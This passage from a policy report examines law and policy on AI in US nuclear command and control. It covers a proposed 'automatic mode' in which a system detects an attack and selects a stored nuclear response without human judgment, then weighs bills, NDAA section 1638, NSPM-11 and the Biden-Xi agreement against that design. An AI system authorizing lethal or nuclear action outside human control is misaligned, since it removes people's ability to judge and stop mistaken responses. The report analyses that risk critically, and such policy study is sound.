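The word "time" matters most for the 2024 design. A president can approve a response's targets and number of weapons in peacetime, but in automatic mode the system determines when an attack has come and therefore when to retaliate. It also chooses among the stored responses, and therefore among sets of targets. The bill would almost certainly have forbidden automatic mode.

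The Air Force has designated NC3 as a weapons system, as Hays mentions when discussing who is responsible for it. A defender of the design would therefore have difficulty arguing that command software is not a weapons system and so falls outside the ban.

The bill would have bound the whole federal government by restricting its spending, but it never became law. BillTrack50's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the Senate version went to committee on May 1, 2023, and died there on January 3, 2025. The House version had 25 co-sponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*.

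The sponsors do not seem to have been responding to Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article, which their findings do not cite. The findings do cite the Nuclear Posture Review, the laws of war, a Human Rights Watch report and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged the government to affirm "existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Automatic mode conflicts with that policy because the system authorizes the response.

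The same Congress did pass a weaker provision, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the text, which has two parts. In the first, Congress gives its view that AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help scientists model how weapons work, but that the government must take care not to put its most critical weapons at greater risk.

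The second part declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of the safeguards it lists is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording does not clearly rule out a dead hand, because "in execution of" concerns what happens after the president has decided. If the peacetime choice counts as the decision, whether a dead hand is allowed depends on whether people still have to act before the weapons launch.

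Automatic mode might comply with section 1638. At present, at least two people must act before a missile launches, and Lowther and McGiffin do not propose to remove the crews. Suppose the system detects an attack, selects the stored response and sends a valid order to a missile silo, where two officers turn their keys. Section 1638 could be read as satisfied because the officers took a positive human action to execute a presidential decision, even though nobody judged whether the attack was real.

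A stricter reading of Section 1638 would forbid such a system. The Pentagon and Strategic Command now turn the president's decision into an order, and a machine that did this by itself would remove people from one stage of executing that decision. The section also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities". If a machine issued the order, valid codes would no longer show the crews that a person had just decided to launch. Congress did not settle which reading is right.

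Even on the stricter reading, the provision would have little force. It is part of a binding act, but it states a policy with the word "should", attaches no penalty and withholds no money. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the campaign group Encode, was therefore too optimistic in claiming that final authorization, which the provision does not mention, would remain "firmly under human control".

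President Trump signed the next defense act on December 18, 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. The most notable in LawAI's summary are a steering committee on advanced AI and a common method for assessing the Pentagon's models. Both could affect which software the military trusts, but neither sets rules for who may order a nuclear launch.

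### Biden and Xi's agreement

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, according to Shanahan, who cites the White House's account. He calls this a "nonbinding consensus". It placed no legal duty on Congress or on Biden's successor, who took office two months later, and Russia was not part of it.

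If the agreement covers both authorization and execution, as Shanahan says, automatic mode would break it, because no person uses judgment at either point during an attack. But a government that wanted such a system could claim that its leader had used judgment beforehand, and the agreement has no shared definition that would settle the argument. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, finds the same gap in the wider international consensus that a human must stay in the loop. He writes that the consensus has "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms", and that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each would apply it.

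In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome urged governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps toward nuclear escalation. In September 2026, he called on Trump and Xi to start talks on nuclear risks and AI at their summit in Washington that month. He complained that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired in February.

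A better definition of human control would have to cover whether approval given in advance counts. Lowther and McGiffin's system qualifies if a leader only has to have approved the plan at some point, but only its manual mode qualifies if a person must judge the actual warning before retaliation begins.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of Strategic Command, described the command's plans for AI in a March 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes at length. The command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton then repeated the human-in-the-loop promise from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word. Trump had been back in office for two months, so the promise had survived the change of administration, at least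 for the time being.

Cotton wanted speed, as Lowther and McGiffin did, but he wanted it for the people making the decision. His goal has much in common with their manual mode, but he does not go as far, because he says nothing in the passage about software that recommends a particular nuclear response. There is no sign that he got the idea from them. Hyten had spoken of a role for AI in NC3 before their second article, and a military command would obviously want faster decisions.

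The command was still at an early stage with AI. Cotton spoke of "opportunities" to "bridge the gap toward" adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture, and said he needed data scientists who knew AI. The head of the NC3 Enterprise Center had asked for similar specialists in 2019. In that passage, Cotton did not name any specific AI system already in service.

Accounts conflict on how much AI is already in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed country intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Yet the same article quotes testimony from Cotton, who was plainly looking for ways to bring AI into the nuclear architecture. Five months later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable took it as a fact that AI was already in parts of NC3, though the published summary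 does not identify them.

The disagreement may be about what counts as AI. Reiner and Wehsener included the automation in Cold War warning systems, and by that standard AI has been in NC3 for decades. Shanahan seems to have newer machine learning in mind. Even so, "no evidence" is too strong a description of American intentions, and he expects AI to enter NC3 within the next decade.

The roundtable's summary divides the jobs that AI might do in nuclear command and control into eight groups, including research, maintenance, communications, planning, monitoring for attacks and support for decisions. Automated launch authority is the extreme end of another group, "force direction", which also includes work that sounds harmless, such as making communications more robust. An official who endorses AI for "nuclear command and control" may therefore mean almost anything from using it to check equipment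 for faults to letting it launch nuclear weapons.

Congress and Strategic Command have publicly endorsed only uses of AI that stop short of launch, but not all of these are low-risk. Participants thought that AI used to support decisions could pose extreme risks, and this is the area Cotton wants to speed up. The Federation suggests starting with tasks such as maintenance and logistics. Using one of these tools later for something more sensitive would require a new review, new tests and new approval. That would at least slow the gradual loss of human control that Johnson fears.

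Shanahan thinks a ban on automatic launch is the easy part, because the danger is well understood, and he worries more about the influence of AI outside the nuclear system. In 2019 he disliked the term "arms control" for AI and preferred to begin with norms, but by 2025 he was warning that without agreements or established norms, countries would become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command. He also wanted leaders to state publicly that people would stay in control, because even suspicion that a country was automating its nuclear decisions could be destabilizing.

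### The Trump administration's position

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which sets policy for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It does not mention nuclear weapons. It replaces Biden's memorandum on the same uses of AI and the associated guidance, and requires the agencies to speed up their use of AI. It also requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days.

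Observers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the memorandum as one of two directives that show a more careful administration. The text gives some support to both readings, since it requires fast deployment as well as reliable and controllable AI, but neither reading establishes what the administration thinks about a dead hand.

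Two definitions in the memorandum would be hard to reconcile with a dead hand. It requires the new directive to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" through whom authority passes, and a machine that authorizes a nuclear response is not an individual. The memorandum also calls for all AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Automatic mode would not meet this requirement unless someone could stop a mistaken response, and Lowther and McGiffin describe no way to do so.

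But these are inferences from general language. A lawyer defending the system could point out that the president, who heads the chain of command, had switched it on. Trump could also change or set aside his own memorandum, which expressly gives no one a right to enforce it in court. By Shanahan's standard, the memorandum should have said plainly that a person would make the launch decision.

Under the memorandum, a classified annex was also due within the same 90 days, by early September. The annex might set strict limits on AI in nuclear command, permit more of it, or not address the subject, and outsiders cannot tell which.

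A separate Pentagon policy makes the law more important. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI must allow "any lawful use" of it. The AI company Anthropic then refused to drop its contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. That dispute was not about nuclear launch, but some participants in the Federation's roundtable wanted AI companies to refuse to let their models have nuclear launch authority. Under Hegseth's policy, a supplier could insist on this only if the law already forbade such a use, and section 1638 does not clearly forbid it.

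The administration has openly supported automation for shooting down fast missiles rather than for retaliating. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited Golden Dome, whose interceptors in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

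Ninety seconds is even less than the six minutes that worried Lowther and McGiffin, so a person could hardly approve each shot. But an interceptor fired at a false alarm might hit nothing, or might destroy a harmless rocket and cause a dangerous crisis, while a dead hand that responded to the same alarm would start a nuclear war. An official can therefore consistently support automatic defense and oppose automatic retaliation.

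### New bills in 2026

Congress returned to the subject in 2026, and this time members proposed explicit bans. Liang attributes the new interest to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, not to any plan for a dead hand. The table draws on her account, MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) and bill text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

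| Proposal | What it would do about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Elissa Slotkin, March) | Prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate them |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Kirsten Gillibrand, June) | Ban AI from targeting them, and class any use of AI in NC3 as "high-consequence" |
| HALO Act (Adam Schiff, June) | Put into law an existing Pentagon policy against removing people from decisions to use them |
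| Senate committee's defense bill for 2027 (June) | Ban AI and autonomy from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |

Schiff introduced his bill three days after Trump replaced Biden's guidance and told agencies to revise their own. Its supporters wanted a law because a restriction that exists only as policy can disappear in such a revision, perhaps without public notice.

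Gillibrand's bill is the broadest. Its "high-consequence" category includes AI that only sorts warning data or routes messages, so the uses that Strategic Command favors would receive extra scrutiny too. Lowther and McGiffin's system would also be hard to reconcile with the bill's ban on targeting, because choosing one stored response over another determines which places the United States will strike, even if the president approved both target lists in advance.

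The Senate committee's version has the best prospects of the four. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the main text. It covers autonomy as well as AI, so the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed could not avoid the ban by using fixed rules instead of AI to match the attack to a response.

But the ban applies to a "decision", and Lowther and McGiffin insist that their system makes none. Congress could settle whether the ban covers it by adding a definition like the one in the 2023 bill, which required human control over when a weapon is used.

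The House committee's version is much less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy but leave most of the details to the department. The two chambers must agree on one text before any ban can become law. The nuclear clause is a very small part of the negotiations; the Senate committee's bill would authorize about $1.15 trillion in defense spending, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026).

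By mid-November 2026 they had not agreed. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The main obstacles were total spending and possible military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the committee, was more hopeful and told reporters that the bill and the defense budget would "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress runs out of time, the new members will have to start again, and section 1638 will remain in force with the word "should" unchanged.
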